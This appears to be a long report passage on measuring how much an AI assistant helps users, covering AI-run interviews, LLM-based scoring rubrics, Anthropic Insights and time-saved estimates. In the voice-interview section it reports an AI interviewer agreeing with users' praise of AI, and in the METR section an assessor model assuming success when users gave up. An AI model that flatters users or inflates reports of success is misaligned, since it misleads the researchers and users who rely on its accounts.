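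Two people rated a sample of the answers from one to five, without labels showing whether an AI or a human had asked the question. Relevance averaged 4.9 for both kinds of interviewer. Specificity, meaning how much concrete detail an answer contained, averaged 3.6 for the AI and 3.8 for the humans. The difference wasn't significant, but one that small was very unlikely to be with only 41 interviews. The results are compatible with a human advantage of up to about 0.7 points, which would matter on a five-point scale. Students also skipped 22 questions with the AI and none with the humans, which may be because a machine is easier to ignore or because 31 questions is too many.

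Geiecke and Jaravel used more experienced interviewers, four people who had PhDs or were finishing them. These four conducted interviews face to face and by text chat, and a GPT-4o model conducted other interviews by text and by voice. Eight sociology PhD students then graded the transcripts against what a top expert might have achieved, without being told which type of interview they were reading.

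| Interview type | Grade against an expert using text chat (1–5) | Grade against an expert face to face (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Human, face to face | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| AI, voice | 3.9 | 3.4 |
| AI, text | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| Human, text | 2.8 | 2.3 |

Each average is based on 15 to 17 grades, with a standard error of about 0.3, so a gap of half a point could easily be due to chance. Graders also disagree. In an earlier round, two experts' grades for the same transcript correlated at only 0.41. Still, the humans did much worse when they had to type. The Copenhagen result may therefore be partly due to the chat format, which keeps human interviewers from using most of their skills.

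Both experiments used models that were small or are now old, and newer ones may interview better. Neither checked whether what people said was true. An earlier economics study by Chopra and Haaland came closer to doing so. They had an AI interview people about why they did or didn't own shares, and found that many non-owners thought investing required a lot of expertise. According to Geiecke and Jaravel, what people said in the interviews predicted the choices they reported in a survey eight months later, and the findings agreed with a separate study by human experts. This suggests the answers were informative, but it doesn't show that people can judge how much a product helped them, which is a harder question.

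### Breakdowns in voice interviews

Voice may suit people who dislike typing, but an AI interviewer can fail in more ways when it speaks. In *When the Interviewer Is a Bot*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave an OpenAI voice model light instructions and had it interview 15 university students about their use of AI. They then classified each of the 428 times the model spoke.

Some failures were easy to notice. The model interrupted people, fell silent for so long that they wondered whether it was still there, and in one case ended the interview while the student was still engaged. Others would be hard to spot from the answers alone. The model was told to ask one question at a time, but 28.7% of the turns that contained a question contained more than one, and students often answered the first and forgot the rest. If the company's interviewer asks "Did you get the refund, and did you have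 to rewrite the letter?" and the user says "Yes, last week", a rater can't tell from the transcript whether to give her a four or a five.

The model also rarely probed people's answers. It asked for an example or more detail in only 4.9% of its turns, and in 27.1% it just acknowledged the last answer. Zhang and colleagues treat these figures as rough because deciding what counts as probing takes judgment. They suggest that researchers set a minimum number of follow-ups on important topics and have software check each question before the model asks it, because instructions alone didn't work.

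For measuring benefit, the AI interviewer's most worrying habit was agreeing with claims about AI. After one student described companies using AI to train staff, the model added that AI could "definitely speed up learning processes." Unlike thanking someone for a detailed answer, telling them that AI is useful supplies part of the evidence the interviewer was supposed to collect.

### What makes an answer useful

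*What Makes a Good Response?* (Ivey, Field and Xiao, 2026) uses 343 interviews from 14 published research projects to examine which answers help researchers most. A language model rated how much each of 16,940 answers contributed to its project's published findings. The model also rated the answers on most of the qualities that textbooks and software designers recommend. On a sample of 100 excerpts, its ratings agreed with people's about as well as people's agreed with each other.

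Relevance to the project's research question was by far the best predictor of how useful an answer was. With other qualities held equal, an answer one standard deviation more relevant was, on average, 0.536 standard deviations more useful. Whether people explained why something mattered to them came second, with a coefficient of 0.137. Specificity (0.056) and length (0.048) had small effects, and clarity had none. Follow-up, direct and indirect questions drew the most useful answers.

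So the extra 65% of text in Copenhagen is less impressive than it sounds. Raters there also judged relevance mainly to the question just asked, and that kind of relevance had a coefficient of only 0.039 in Ivey and colleagues' analysis. Researchers can get relevant answers to all 31 of a system's questions and still learn little about what they wanted to know.

This analysis is somewhat circular, because researchers publish answers that bear on their research questions. If they overlooked an unexpected harm, the answer describing it would count as useless. The results are therefore a better guide to collecting evidence on a chosen question, such as whether the task got done, than to finding questions the company forgot to ask.

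### Scale and depth

Cotter, De and Kumar (2026), in *Qualitative Researchers Point Out The Limitations of AI’s Contributions*, argue that Anthropic Interviewer can produce qualitative data but can't carry out qualitative inquiry. An interviewer's background affects what people will tell them. Someone who grew up poor, for example, may talk more freely about debt with an interviewer who did too. Good researchers also keep examining how their own assumptions affect what they hear, and tell readers about it. Cotter and colleagues say an AI can't draw on a background of its own or examine its assumptions in this way, and that fixed instructions keep it from responding to a person as a human would. On this view, conducting 80,508 short interviews doesn't make up for their lack of depth.

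The reader Fadi Najadat agreed with much of this but asked what researchers should do when a study needs thousands of interviews in many languages. Human interviewers could hardly have done the December study. Not having a human interviewer can also help. Five of the 15 students in Zhang and colleagues' study felt more comfortable because nobody seemed to be watching or judging them, and some French voters told Geiecke and Jaravel much the same about discussing politics. But feeling comfortable didn't always mean saying more. One of the 15 students felt no need to go into depth with a machine.

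Cotter and colleagues are probably right about research that aims to understand how people see their lives. The company with versions A and B has a narrower question, whether the refund arrived, and asking everyone in the same way makes the two groups easier to compare. Depth matters more when the company is deciding what to measure, or when it gets results that it can't explain. In either case, a few dozen interviews by a skilled person would be worth the money. Cotter and colleagues also complain that Anthropic didn't say what prompts or hypotheses guided its follow-ups in the December study. The company can meet the demand for openness by publishing its guide and the interviewer's instructions, and by disclosing its own interest in the result.

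### An interview that leads less

A guide for the company's day-14 interview might look like this:

| Order | Main question | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Two weeks ago you asked the assistant about an electricity bill. What has happened with that since?" | Names one task and assumes no result |
| 2 | "What did you do with the assistant's answer?" | Asks for events, including any repairs to the letter |
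| 3 or 4, at random | "What, if anything, went well?" | Two follow-ups |
| 3 or 4, at random | "What, if anything, went badly?" | Two follow-ups |
| 5 | "Are you using the assistant more, less or not at all now? Why?" | Works for people who stayed and people who left |
| 6 | "Is there anything I should have asked about?" | Catches what the guide missed |

The first question is about the task the rubric scores. The company takes this task from the log with the user's consent. Asking how helpful the assistant is in general would get only an opinion. Randomizing the order of the third and fourth questions spreads the effect of order evenly over good and bad experiences and lets the company measure it, though order can still affect answers.

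The interviewer should ask about harm as thoroughly as it asks about benefits. For both, it should ask for something that happened and follow up equally often. It should thank people for detail without agreeing or disagreeing with their view of the assistant. Its instructions shouldn't mention which version the person used or which one the company hopes will do better.

The company also has to reach people who have stopped using the product. They won't see a pop-up, so the company should sample from everyone it assigned to A or B on the first day and send invitations by email. People who left may be reluctant to reply to the company, and an outside firm might get more replies. The company should report how many people in each group replied, including how many of those who had left.

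Interviewing only current users can make a comparison between two versions badly wrong. Suppose each version gets the task done for 60 users in 100. Of the 40 it fails, 10 leave within two weeks under version A and 30 leave under version B, which is more annoying when it fails. Among the users who remain, A succeeded for 60 out of 90, or 67%, and B for 60 out of 70, or 86%. Version B would look far better because more of the users it failed had left and were not interviewed.

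## Turning interviews into scores

The AI assessor scores the transcript of each day-14 interview from one to five. The rubric describes each score, but careful readers can still apply it differently. Suppose a user says, "They've agreed to pay me back, but I haven't seen the money yet." One reader might give a three because the refund is outstanding, and another might give a five because the dispute is over. A codebook settles such cases in advance by adding worked examples and rules for borderline cases to the rubric. The assessor and any human readers should use the same version.

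### Scoring one transcript

*Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias* (Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao, 2023) includes the instructions used to label interviews with parents in Bangladesh about their hopes for their children. The label "religious aspirations" applies only if a parent wants a religious path for the child's future, and not if the child is already on one. The instructions then give four worked examples, each with a reason, and the label doesn't apply in two of them. Negative examples like these are worth including because models can apply labels too freely, as the models in that study did even with the examples.

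For each interview, the assessor should copy out what the user said about the result before it chooses a score. Its record for the woman with the electricity bill might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Task | Dispute an electricity bill |
| Evidence | "They said that rule doesn't cover my contract." "There's a late fee now, because I'd stopped paying." |
| Evidence pointing the other way | "It was a really good letter, though." |
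| Score | 1, worse off |
| Reason | She lost money by acting on the answer |

A reviewer can check a score in seconds by reading the quotations beside it instead of rereading the interview. Software can also check that each quotation occurs in the transcript. In *Conversation as Measurement in Clinical Encounters*, Chen, Mau and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5 pick out the questions people asked during medical visits, and 93.3% of the extracted questions matched the transcript exactly except for capitalization. A person checked 100 of them and found that 99 were genuine, so most mismatches were probably small copying errors. Software won't catch a genuine quotation that fails to support its score.

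The codebook also needs examples where the assessor should return "not enough evidence", because a model shown only scored examples may give a score even when the evidence is insufficient.

Two people then independently score a sample of the same interviews without seeing the assessor's scores. A third person reads both sets of reasons and settles any disagreements. This last step, called adjudication, produces the trusted labels for the calibration sample and shows where the codebook is vague.

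The company should expect to revise the codebook several times. For a 2025 study of Claude conversations, Anthropic labeled some public chat logs by hand and revised its definitions and prompts until people and Claude agreed more than 80% of the time. This is a sensible way to find bad wording, but 80% agreement doesn't always mean the assessor is good. If 80% of users finish their task, an assessor that always answers "finished" will agree with people 80% of the time. Agreement on the cases used for revision also overstates how well the final version works, so the company should measure agreement again on new interviews.

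### The productivity scale

In its April 2026 economic analysis, Anthropic used Claude to score how AI had changed the productivity of the people in its 81,000 interviews, on a scale from 1 to 7. A score of 1 meant that AI had made the person less productive, and 2 meant no change. The other scores meant a slight (3), moderate (4), substantial (5), large (6, worded as "much more productive") or transformative (7) gain.

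Someone who made a website in four or five days, when it used to take months, got a 7. Someone who halved the time on a task that might have taken four hours got a 5. The average score was 5.1.

Five of the seven points describe improvements because most people had positive things to say. On Anthropic's original scale, almost everyone got a 6 or a 7, so the scores did little to tell people apart. Changing the scale fixed that, but it also lowered the average, even though what people had said was the same. Readers therefore need the description of a 5 to interpret the average of 5.1. If they assume that 4 is neutral, as it is on the scale Anthropic used for changes in speed in the same analysis, they will think the gains were much smaller than people reported.

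These descriptions, or anchors, are also vague. One accountant described a tool that cut a two-hour task to 15 minutes. That could be a 5, 6 or 7, depending on how often the task comes up and how the assessor interprets "much more." The rubric for versions A and B avoids some of this vagueness by using events, such as a refund arriving, as anchors.

Vague anchors also make it harder to know when to abstain. Claude gave a 2 to someone who said AI had helped fix the code on a website but had needed several passes to get it right. The code did get fixed, and the quotation contains nothing about how long the job would have taken without AI. Under a stricter codebook, the assessor would have left the score blank.

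### What the silent 42% could do to the average

Anthropic's interviewer had no set question about productivity, so 42% of respondents gave no clear indication of whether AI had made them more productive. Another 3% reported no change or a loss. Anthropic evidently didn't count the 42% as "no change", or the 3% would have been far higher, but it doesn't specify in its article whether the average of 5.1 includes them.

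If it does, 5.1 describes 58% of respondents, and the average for everyone depends on what the others would have said:

average for everyone = 0.58 × 5.1 + 0.42 × average for the silent people

| If the silent people averaged | Everyone would average |
|---|---|
| 1 (less productive) | 3.4 |
| 2 (no change) | 3.8 |
| 3 (slightly more productive) | 4.2 |
| 5.1 (like the rest) | 5.1 |
| 7 (transformatively more productive) | 5.9 |

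The first and last rows are the absolute limits, and neither is believable. The range from 3.8 to 5.1 is more realistic, but it still runs from just below "moderately" to "substantially" more productive. Interviewing more people wouldn't narrow it if the rate of silence stayed at 42%.

If the 3% and the 42% are both shares of all respondents, then 55% of them described a gain, as did 95% of those whose answers could be scored. A journalist could accurately report either figure.

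Treating the silent people like the rest assumes that silence is random, which it probably isn't. People with dramatic gains have more reason to mention them, while someone who saves ten minutes a week may not think it worth mentioning. The interviewer also followed up on whatever people had already raised. Both would make the scored group look better than the whole group. But someone who has used AI at work every day for two years may have stopped noticing how much it helps. Others may have talked about companionship or an illness instead, and a productivity score may not make sense for a retired person. The true average for people who use AI at work is probably below 5.1, but we can't tell from the interviews how far below.

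The remedy is to ask about the topics directly, and Anthropic says structured surveys should do this to confirm these findings. It launched a monthly survey in April 2026 and published the first results in its *Economic Index June 2026 Report* (2026).

Far fewer answers should be missing from the company's day-14 interview, because the interviewer names the task and asks what happened. Suppose the assessor can't score 5% of interviews in each group. On a five-point scale, the missing scores could move each group's average across a range of 0.2 points (5% of the four points between the lowest and highest score), and the difference between versions across a range of 0.4. If the company hopes to detect an improvement smaller than 0.4 points, it should ask the users with missing scores again.

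### What patients don't mention

With most interviews, nobody knows what people would have said about a topic they didn't mention. Chen and colleagues could check, because they had both transcripts of visits to ear, nose and throat clinics and questionnaires the patients had filled in about their voice, cough or swallowing, usually shortly before seeing the specialist. Each questionnaire had ten items, scored from 0 to 4, with higher scores for worse symptoms. The researchers had GPT-5 infer the patients' answers from transcripts of 245 visits and told it to abstain if the transcript contained no direct evidence.

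It abstained on 63.0% of the 2,730 items, even though such visits are meant for discussing symptoms. When it gave a score, the score was off by one point on average. Its agreement with patients, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.508, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It also tended to rate patients as healthier than they had reported, by about 0.4 points.

GPT-5 doesn't seem to have misread the transcripts. One of the researchers spent about 13 hours checking 120 items and judged that the evidence supported every score and every abstention. One person reviewing the model's answers is a weaker check than scoring the items independently, but the result still suggests that patients never mentioned most of the missing information. Some may not have repeated what they had just written on a form, so people could be more forthcoming in an interview if they haven't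 filled one in first.

Patients mentioned physical difficulties more often than the effects on their wellbeing, though there were exceptions. Voice patients often talked about trouble being heard but rarely about feeling handicapped or left out of conversations. People with swallowing problems mentioned difficulty with solids or liquids more often than whether they still enjoyed eating. A company that wants to measure wellbeing from open conversations should therefore expect more blanks than one that wants to know about refunds. It also can't assume that people who didn't mention a problem don't have one.

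Making the assessor guess is a poor way to fill the blanks. In *Leveraging Interview-Informed LLMs to Model Survey Responses*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025) had three models use interviews with 19 after-school program staff to predict the staff's answers to a questionnaire about why they exercised. The models captured the overall pattern, but their answers varied less than the real ones and were less accurate on negatively worded questions. With only 19 people, this is suggestive at best. But if guesses vary too little, they will hide the people who gained or lost most. Replacing the blanks with guesses also makes it impossible to calculate the range in the table above.

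### Errors that depend on who is speaking

Ashwin and colleagues studied 2,407 interviews with Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi neighbors around Cox's Bazar in Bangladesh. Trained sociologists labeled 789 of the interviews by hand. The researchers tested three language models against these labels: gpt-3.5-turbo, a ChatGPT model of the time, and two versions of Meta's Llama 2. The models worked from machine translations into English, and the average answer was only about 14 words long.

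ChatGPT matched the sociologists on 90.9% of decisions, but a program that never applied any labels would also do well, because most labels don't apply to most answers. The F1 score is a fairer measure. It runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a model finds most of the real cases without adding many false ones. ChatGPT averaged 0.41 and the Llama models averaged less than 0.3. Small classifiers that the researchers trained on the sociologists' labels averaged 0.54.

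The language models applied most labels too often, and overused some much more than others. The sociologists found secular aspirations about 1.2 times as often as religious ones, while ChatGPT found them about three times as often. A researcher using ChatGPT's labels would have greatly overestimated how common secular aspirations were relative to religious ones.

Ashwin and colleagues were more worried that the errors were related to who was speaking. They tested whether characteristics such as refugee status, sex, education and income predicted each model's mistakes. They found evidence of this for one of 19 labels with the small classifiers, but strong evidence for many labels with the language models. According to the sociologists' labels, refugees were more likely than their neighbors to express low educational ambitions for their children. According to ChatGPT's labels, they were less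 likely to, though the difference was not statistically significant. ChatGPT's labels also showed a significant difference between parents of sons and parents of daughters, for which the sociologists' labels gave no evidence.

A measured difference between two groups can change direction when the assessor misses more successes in one group than in the other. Suppose the company interviews 100 people who write in their first language and 100 who write in their second, to find out whether its assistant helps the first group more. The assessor is good at recognizing the successes that first-language users describe, but misses 30% of those that second-language users describe, because their descriptions are less clear.

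| | Really benefited | Assessor finds | Assessor wrongly adds | Assessor's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 first-language users | 50 | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| 100 second-language users | 60 | 42 | 4 | 46 |

The assistant actually helped ten more of the second-language users, but the assessor counted four fewer. The assessor is right about 168 of the 200 people, or 84%, so its overall accuracy does not reveal this error.

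Random assignment gives versions A and B a similar mix of both groups, so this error wouldn't make a worse version look better by itself. It matters when the company asks who benefits most, as Anthropic did in its economic analysis. Productivity scores there were highest for people in management (mostly entrepreneurs building a business with Claude) and computing, and lowest for scientists and lawyers. Entrepreneurs may gain more, but they may also describe the same gain in grander terms than lawyers do. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to score a sample from each occupation by hand and ask for details such as hours spent.

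Comparisons between groups can be wrong when the assessor infers the groups from the same transcripts it scores. Among people who said who benefited from their productivity gains, 80% of senior professionals named themselves, compared with 60% of people early in their careers. But Claude had put many people in the senior group because they mentioned running a business. Business owners keep more of what they gain, so some of the difference may come from how Claude sorted people.

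### How much newer models have improved

The models in the Bangladesh study are now very old. Ashwin and colleagues suspected in 2023 that better models would have the same limitations, and their peer-reviewed 2025 version, which lists Llama 3 among its keywords, reaches the same conclusion. But a June 2026 benchmark, *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* by Marston, Kreutzer and colleagues, suggests that accuracy, at least, has improved a great deal. It tested 46 configurations of 20 models on 150 transcripts. Each transcript contained a refugee's answer to a question about what they still needed, and the model had to choose the main need from nine categories, such as food or physical safety.

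Two experienced people labeled the transcripts first, and a lead researcher settled the 5.3% of cases where they disagreed. Before that, their agreement was 0.938 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Of the 46 configurations, 32 scored at least 0.80, the usual threshold for calling a coder reliable, when compared with the settled labels. The best, a version of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.922, and the worst scored 0.169. The Gemini configuration chose the same main need as the people in 92.6% of cases, and when it differed, it usually chose a need the refugee had also presented as important.

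Settings made a large difference to scores. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.651 when it answered immediately and 0.838 when it could reason first. Each model labeled every transcript seven times, and the reliable ones gave the same answer each time, so taking the most common answer from repeated runs of a reliable model won't remove many of its mistakes.

These results are good evidence that current models can follow a clear codebook about as consistently as trained people. They don't settle whether the errors still depend on who is speaking, because Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the transcripts from outlines that specified each fictional refugee's main need and way of talking. Real interviews contain translation problems and answers that fit no outline. Several of the researchers work for KoboToolbox, a data-collection platform that offers AI coding. But they disclosed this, kept the people who made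 the trusted labels away from the prompts, and reported results for every model.

The models' remaining mistakes weren't spread evenly either. Of 14 reliable configurations examined more closely, 13 made disproportionately many errors about physical safety. Six often failed to recognize discrimination and recorded only the service the person was refused. If a clinic turned someone away because of their ethnicity, such a model would list the need as medical treatment, and an aid agency might respond by sending more medicine. In real data, people who face discrimination are likely to belong to particular groups, so this error would depend on who is speaking after all.

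None of the 14 did well with needs that belonged under "other." They tended to pick the nearest named category instead. An assessor with the same tendency would score an interview that should get "not enough evidence", so the company should include plenty of unscorable interviews in its tests.

Marston and colleagues recommend that people review every transcript in the categories where models do badly and spot-check the rest. This saves work, but if the model files a safety problem under food, people will read that transcript only if the spot check happens to include it. The company could have people review every interview that scored a one, plus a random sample of the others, with the same number from A and B. The random sample would catch harms the assessor missed.

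### Scores that come from the interviewer's words

A transcript also contains the interviewer's side of the conversation, which an assessor can mistake for evidence. In *When Consistency Becomes Bias*, Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues (2026) trained programs to recognize depression from three collections of interviews, two in English and one in Italian. They gave some programs only the participants' words and others only the interviewer's.

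The programs given none of the participants' words often did as well as those that used them, or better. On the Italian interviews, one type of program had an F1 score of 0.98 using the interviewer's words and 0.79 using the participants'. In the English interviews, questions such as "Do you still go to therapy now?" and their follow-ups revealed information about the participants. The interviewer asked whether therapy was useful when someone was still going, so the program could learn to use the question instead of the answer.

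The advantage was less consistent on interviews that the researchers had held back for a final test. In one English collection, the program that had scored 0.98 on the Italian interviews scored 0.53 using the interviewer's words, compared with 0.68 using the participants'. These programs could also learn the shortcut from the labeled examples they were trained on. A general-purpose language model working from a codebook hasn't had that training, so the result may not apply to it.

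The interviewer's mistakes could still mislead the assessor. Suppose a user says "It's all sorted now" about her electricity bill, meaning that she gave up and paid. If the AI interviewer replies "I'm so glad the letter worked!" and she doesn't correct it, the assessor may score the interview as a five. The risk is greater when the same model conducts and scores the interviews, as Claude did for Anthropic, because it may misunderstand her in the same way twice.

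The assessor should see the whole conversation, including the interviewer's words, because an answer like "Yes, last week" is meaningless without the question. But it should quote only the user. The company can test the assessor by replacing the users' answers with blanks in a few hundred transcripts and scoring them again. The assessor should abstain on nearly all of them. If it still scores many of them, it is relying on the interviewer's words, and the company should change the prompt or the interview guide before using the results.

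## Estimating benefit from interaction logs

Logs cover every session, whereas most users will never give the company an interview. Reading logs is also cheap. Tamkin and colleagues estimated in 2024 that running 100,000 conversations through Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, cost $48.81. But people type messages to get something done and may barely mention whether the product helped them, so an assessor has to infer the benefit.

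### How Anthropic Insights works

A researcher writes a fixed set of questions, which Anthropic calls facets. Claude reads each conversation in a sample and answers every question about it. Some questions are open-ended, such as "what task is the user working on?" Others, such as whether the assistant pushes back on the user, have a yes-or-no, multiple-choice or numeric answer. Ordinary software handles anything it can count, such as the number of messages.

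For multiple-choice and numeric questions, the system then tallies the answers. For open-ended questions, Claude answers each one in a sentence or two per conversation, leaving out private details. Software converts each answer into a list of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings get similar numbers, and an algorithm called k-means groups them into clusters. Claude reads examples from each cluster and writes a name and description for it. The system drops any cluster with too few conversations or accounts. Researchers see the tallies and descriptions but never the conversations.

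To test accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial chats on known topics. The system put 94% of them in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. This is good evidence that the system can identify what people talk about, but much weaker evidence that it could identify who benefited, because the topic is nearly always clear from a conversation and the result often isn't.

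Researchers can also check a model's labels against records that don't depend on a model's reading. Anthropic had a model classify sessions with Claude Code, its coding agent, by the kind of work involved. In more than 90% of the sessions labeled as creating or modifying code, automatic records confirmed that lines of code had changed. The company could do the same wherever it has such records, but a changed line of code may still be useless to the person who asked for it.

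### Questions that invent their own answers

Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) gives guidance for outside researchers who were using the tool. Its first warning is about questions that force an answer. If a researcher asks for each user's attitude toward running, Claude will find one in every conversation. It might infer that someone who asked for book recommendations dislikes running because they prefer to sit down. If a researcher asks what went wrong, Claude will find a fault even in a conversation where nothing did.

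Suppose 40 of every 1,000 conversations with version A contain a real problem, and 80 of every 1,000 with version B do. An assessor that has to name a problem in every conversation will report 1,000 for both, so the totals won't show that B has twice as many real problems. The question "How did the assistant help this user?" has the same flaw, because the assessor will report a benefit for every user. Anthropic recommends adding an option such as "nothing notable", or using a separate classifier to pick out the relevant conversations first.

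The second warning is that cluster labels exaggerate problems. The prompt used to write them slightly favors clusters that clearly describe harmful behavior, because Anthropic also uses the tool to look for misuse. Claude also tends to name an issue when asked about harm, so it can label ordinary legal guidance "uncredentialed legal advice" and a correct answer without hedging "overconfidence." Labels also tend to reflect the most worrying conversations in a cluster rather than the typical ones. Anthropic therefore advises against using the labels to estimate how common a harm is.

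Cluster sizes are unreliable too. Two runs on the same conversations produce different clusters, and each conversation goes into only one cluster, although Anthropic estimates that about 10% of Claude.ai conversations cover several topics. If the company clustered the logs of versions A and B separately, some of the differences between them would come from the clustering. The company should instead count the conversations in fixed categories, using the same prompt for both versions, and read the clusters only to see what each category contains.

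The third warning matters most for measuring benefit. The original paper tested questions about topics, not about users' emotional state or the model's behavior, so its accuracy figures don't show that findings about how users felt are accurate.

Bad questions are hard to detect when nobody can read the conversations behind the answers, so Anthropic had the outside researchers try their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chats they could read. But WildChat contains more casual and creative use than Claude's traffic, and some questions that worked on WildChat produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic. Anthropic withheld all the answers to one question because it strongly suspected that a badly phrased prompt had made them misleading.

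The company can avoid some of this by asking users for permission to have staff read a few hundred of its own logs. Its questions might look like this:

| Question about each log | Allowed answers | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| What did the user first ask for? | One sentence | Describes the task without judging the result |
| Could the task be finished inside the session? | Yes, no, can't tell | A translation could, but a refund couldn't |
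| What evidence is there of the result? | A quotation, or "none" | Makes "none" an ordinary answer |
| Did the user have to correct the assistant? | Yes, no | Helps separate a four from a five on the rubric |
| Did the user report a loss caused by the assistant? | A quotation, or "nothing in the log" | Doesn't treat silence as proof that no loss occurred |
| How long did the session last? | Computed from the timestamps | Needs no guess by the assessor |

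### Estimating time saved

Hours are easier to interpret than clusters, so researchers have also asked models to estimate time saved. Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) covers 100,000 conversations on Claude.ai. Claude made two estimates for each: how many hours a competent professional would need to do the same work without AI, and how many minutes the user had spent doing it with AI. The saving is then

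share of time saved = 1 − (time with AI ÷ time without AI)

By these estimates, the average task would have taken about 90 minutes without AI, and Claude reduced the time by about 80%. The savings ranged from 20% for checking diagnostic images to about 95% for compiling information from reports. In an extreme case, people took 11 minutes to develop a curriculum, which Claude estimated would otherwise have taken 4.5 hours.

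If a 90-minute task takes 18 minutes with AI, the user saves 80% of the time, which is the same as working five times as fast. If the user then spends 20 minutes checking the result outside the chat, the task takes 38 minutes and the saving drops to 58%, or 2.4 times as fast. If the check shows that the answer is useless and the user has to do the whole task by hand, it takes 128 minutes, 42% longer than without AI.

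The prompt told Claude to include time spent applying its suggestions outside the conversation, where this was directly relevant. But that time usually isn't in the transcript, so Claude could only guess. Anthropic acknowledges that its method can't account for the time people spend checking and refining Claude's work afterwards, and that its estimates of time saved may therefore be too high. It also notes that randomized trials have typically found smaller savings, ranging from 56% down to negative values, though many tested earlier models.

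Comparing the user with a professional can make the estimate too low or too high. The woman with the electricity bill spent four minutes on a letter that would have taken her an hour. A professional with all the facts might have written it in 20 minutes, so Claude's method would estimate that the assistant saved her 16 minutes instead of 56. Someone who would never have written a letter saved no time, although they may have gained in another way.

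### How well Claude estimates time

Anthropic tested the estimates in two ways. First, it reworded the prompt and had Claude repeat the estimates for 1,800 conversations. Estimates from different wordings correlated at 0.89 to 0.93 on a logarithmic scale, which compares times by ratio so that a few very long tasks don't dominate. This shows that the method gives consistent results, but Claude could make the same mistake under every wording.

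Second, it gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the titles and descriptions of 1,000 software tasks from open-source projects. Developers had estimated how long each task would take and then recorded how long it actually took.

| Who estimated | Rank correlation with actual time | Correlation on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Claude | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Claude, shown ten solved examples | 0.39 | 0.48 |

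A rank correlation measures how well the estimates order tasks from shortest to longest. Anthropic concludes that Claude is only slightly worse than the developers, which is fair for the first column but generous for the second. The test was hard, though, because Claude saw only a short description, while the developers knew the code.

Neither column can confirm the 80% figure, because doubling every estimate leaves a correlation unchanged. Suppose a task takes an hour without AI and half an hour with it. The true saving is 50%, but if Claude guesses two hours without AI, the estimated saving is 75%. Claude did tend to guess too high overall, overestimating short tasks and underestimating long ones. The test also covered only software tasks, and only the time they take without AI. Anthropic says it lacks real-world data to validate the estimates for the conversations themselves.

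Anthropic considers the method useful for comparing tasks and tracking changes over time. To compare versions A and B, though, the company would also have to check whether the method's error is the same for both. The assessor is prompted to estimate how long a professional would take to complete the tasks "done by the Assistant." If a user asks for a letter and version B adds a timeline and a two-page summary of consumer law, the assessor may credit B with another hour of work that the user never wanted. The company could reduce this problem by having the assessor estimate the time from the user's request, before it sees either answer.

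Errors in these estimates carry over into anything calculated from them. Anthropic used them to project that current AI, if adopted everywhere over ten years, could add 1.8 percentage points a year to US productivity growth. *ChatGPT, Claude and Productivity*, by the consultancy Generation Digital, reports that Anthropic later reduced this to about 1.0 point to account for how reliably Claude completes tasks.

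### METR's study of its own staff

In February 2026, METR applied a similar method to 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of its technical staff had produced in January. It measured time with AI from the transcripts' timestamps, by dividing each day into 10-minute windows and counting those in which the person typed at least one message. Each window counted only once, even if the person was running several sessions. This is better than having a model guess the time, but it misses windows in which the person reviewed code without typing a message.

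To estimate the time needed without AI, GPT-4o first shortened the transcripts by summarizing the agent's actions while keeping the code changes. GPT-5 then estimated how long an experienced engineer who knew the project would take to produce the successful parts. Its instructions excluded failed and abandoned work, bugs the agent had introduced, and time spent setting up agents, which nobody would need to do without AI.

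Dividing the second time by the first gave factors from about 2 to 12 for the seven people. Allowing for day-to-day variation widened the range to about 1.5 to 13.

METR checked GPT-5's time estimates against 34 human estimates. Four staff members estimated 26 of their own sessions, and another estimated eight from the resulting code changes and issue descriptions. GPT-5 was typically within a factor of two or three of the human estimates, and the correlation on a logarithmic scale was 0.83. This is not directly comparable with the 0.46 in Anthropic's test, because GPT-5 saw what had happened in the session and METR compared its answers with people's guesses rather than with recorded times. GPT-5's answers and the human guesses could both be wrong in the same direction.

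METR calls its factors a soft upper bound on how much more productive people became. When it asked several staff members how much faster Claude Code had made them on particular days, every answer was below the estimate from their transcripts. People can also misjudge their own speedup, but METR gives good reasons to think the transcript estimates overstate the gain.

One is task substitution, where people use AI for work they wouldn't otherwise have done. Of the eight code changes one staff member estimated, 3.5 were in this category, and they made up about 47% of the estimated time without AI. A tool that would take two days to build by hand counts as two days of work, even if it's only nice to have and nobody would have spent that long on it.

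Task selection also raises the factors. People use an agent for tasks where they expect it to help, and only those tasks produce transcripts. The factors therefore cover the tasks best suited to AI and not the rest of someone's job.

A user's silence can also be mistaken for success. GPT-5 was instructed to treat a task as successful if the user moved on to a new topic without complaint. METR found that it also tended to assume success when people quit, although it was instructed to give no credit if the agent had failed and the user left. Suppose someone spends 100 minutes with an agent on ten tasks that would each take an hour by hand. If all ten count as successes, the factor is 6. If three of them failed and the user gave up without saying so, it should be 4.2. GPT-5 also judged each transcript separately, so it couldn't tell when a new session was a second attempt at the same task or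 undid earlier work.

Finally, METR's staff specialize in the work they do, so they would have finished many tasks faster than the engineer GPT-5 was told to imagine.

### From one task to a whole day

METR gives the example of a researcher who spends four hours a day coding with Claude Code and four hours in meetings. If the coding goes four times as fast and the meetings go no faster, the day produces

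(4 × 4 + 4 × 1) ÷ 8 = 20 ÷ 8 = 2.5

times as much as it would have without AI. A headline that the researcher is "four times as productive" would be wrong even if the estimate for coding were perfect.

Task substitution reduces the gain further. The four hours of coding count as 16 hours of work by hand. If the researcher wouldn't otherwise have done half of that work, and that half was worth nothing, the useful total falls from 20 hours to 12 and the gain from 2.5 times to 1.5. If the extra work was worth half the hours it would have taken by hand, the gain is 2.0. An evaluator can't tell from a log what the extra work was worth, so they have to ask the researcher or report a range.

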